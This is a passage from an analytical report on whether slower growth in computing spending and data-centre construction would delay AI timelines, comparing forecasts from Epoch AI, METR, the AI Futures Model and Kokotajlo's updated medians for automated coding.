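Construction times may slow computing before the ceiling does. Epoch AI estimates that every tenfold increase in a company's computing adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using it. Buying chips takes about six months, and building a data centre takes one to two years. An investment of around $300 billion would require new chip factories, which take four to five years to build. At OpenAI's 2025 growth rate, a trillion-dollar cluster would be possible around 2030, but longer lead times would delay it to about 2035. The later date implies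 average growth of roughly 1.5-fold a year, the rate the "trend slows" case uses after 2027.

The delay could be smaller. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, and Epoch AI accepts that lead times might grow by only four months per tenfold increase. Its argument also applies to a company's total computing, so training runs could keep growing for a year or two by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *AI 2030* found that current trends could continue until 2030, and that a change in investor sentiment is among the most credible reasons they might not. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about AI in Europe, is more pessimistic about supply. It projects that growth in the world's AI computing will fall from 2.2-fold a year to 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because of a shortage of the machines that print advanced chips.

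Models in which AI automates research are less sensitive to such a slowdown. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) assumes compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, after which annual growth slows from twofold in 2030 to 1.25-fold by 2058. Its median date for 99% automation of AI research is still 2032. The date depends most on how quickly software improvements become harder to find and how much extra capability is needed to automate more tasks.

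METR's sensitivity analysis never varies the path of compute, so its result doesn't show that a spending ceiling would be harmless. The path also assumes fairly fast growth. In Cotra's model, physical compute grows only 1.36-fold a year once spending has reached 1% of GDP, and METR's path doesn't slow to that rate until the 2050s. METR does list slower growth in compute and staff around 2030 as something that could delay superhuman AI researchers beyond 2036, but only in combination with a lack of new technical ideas.

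With typical settings, the AI Futures Model predicts AI that surpasses the best human programmers in December 2031, about five years later than its predecessor did. Slower projected growth in computing and staff accounts for about one of those years. Treating experiments as an input to research, where the old model counted only labour, accounts for another. The largest share, about two years, comes from lower estimates of how much AI speeds up research before it can fully automate coding.

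Computing also affects what happens after that point. When a user changed one setting to delay AI's automation of coding until 2040, the step from there to superintelligence took more than four years instead of 2.7. The developers thought this was mainly because computing would be growing more slowly by then. But in 38% of the model's simulations, once AI has taken over research, its improving judgement about which experiments to run is enough to accelerate progress without any more computing. A spending ceiling would do little to stop AI progress in those runs.

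The group has since moved its forecasts earlier despite the expected slowdown. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Daniel Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened timelines slightly further. On the trend path, the largest training run in 2028 costs about $9 billion, or 0.03% of GDP. If Kokotajlo is right, AI will take over much of AI research while spending is still far below the ceiling.
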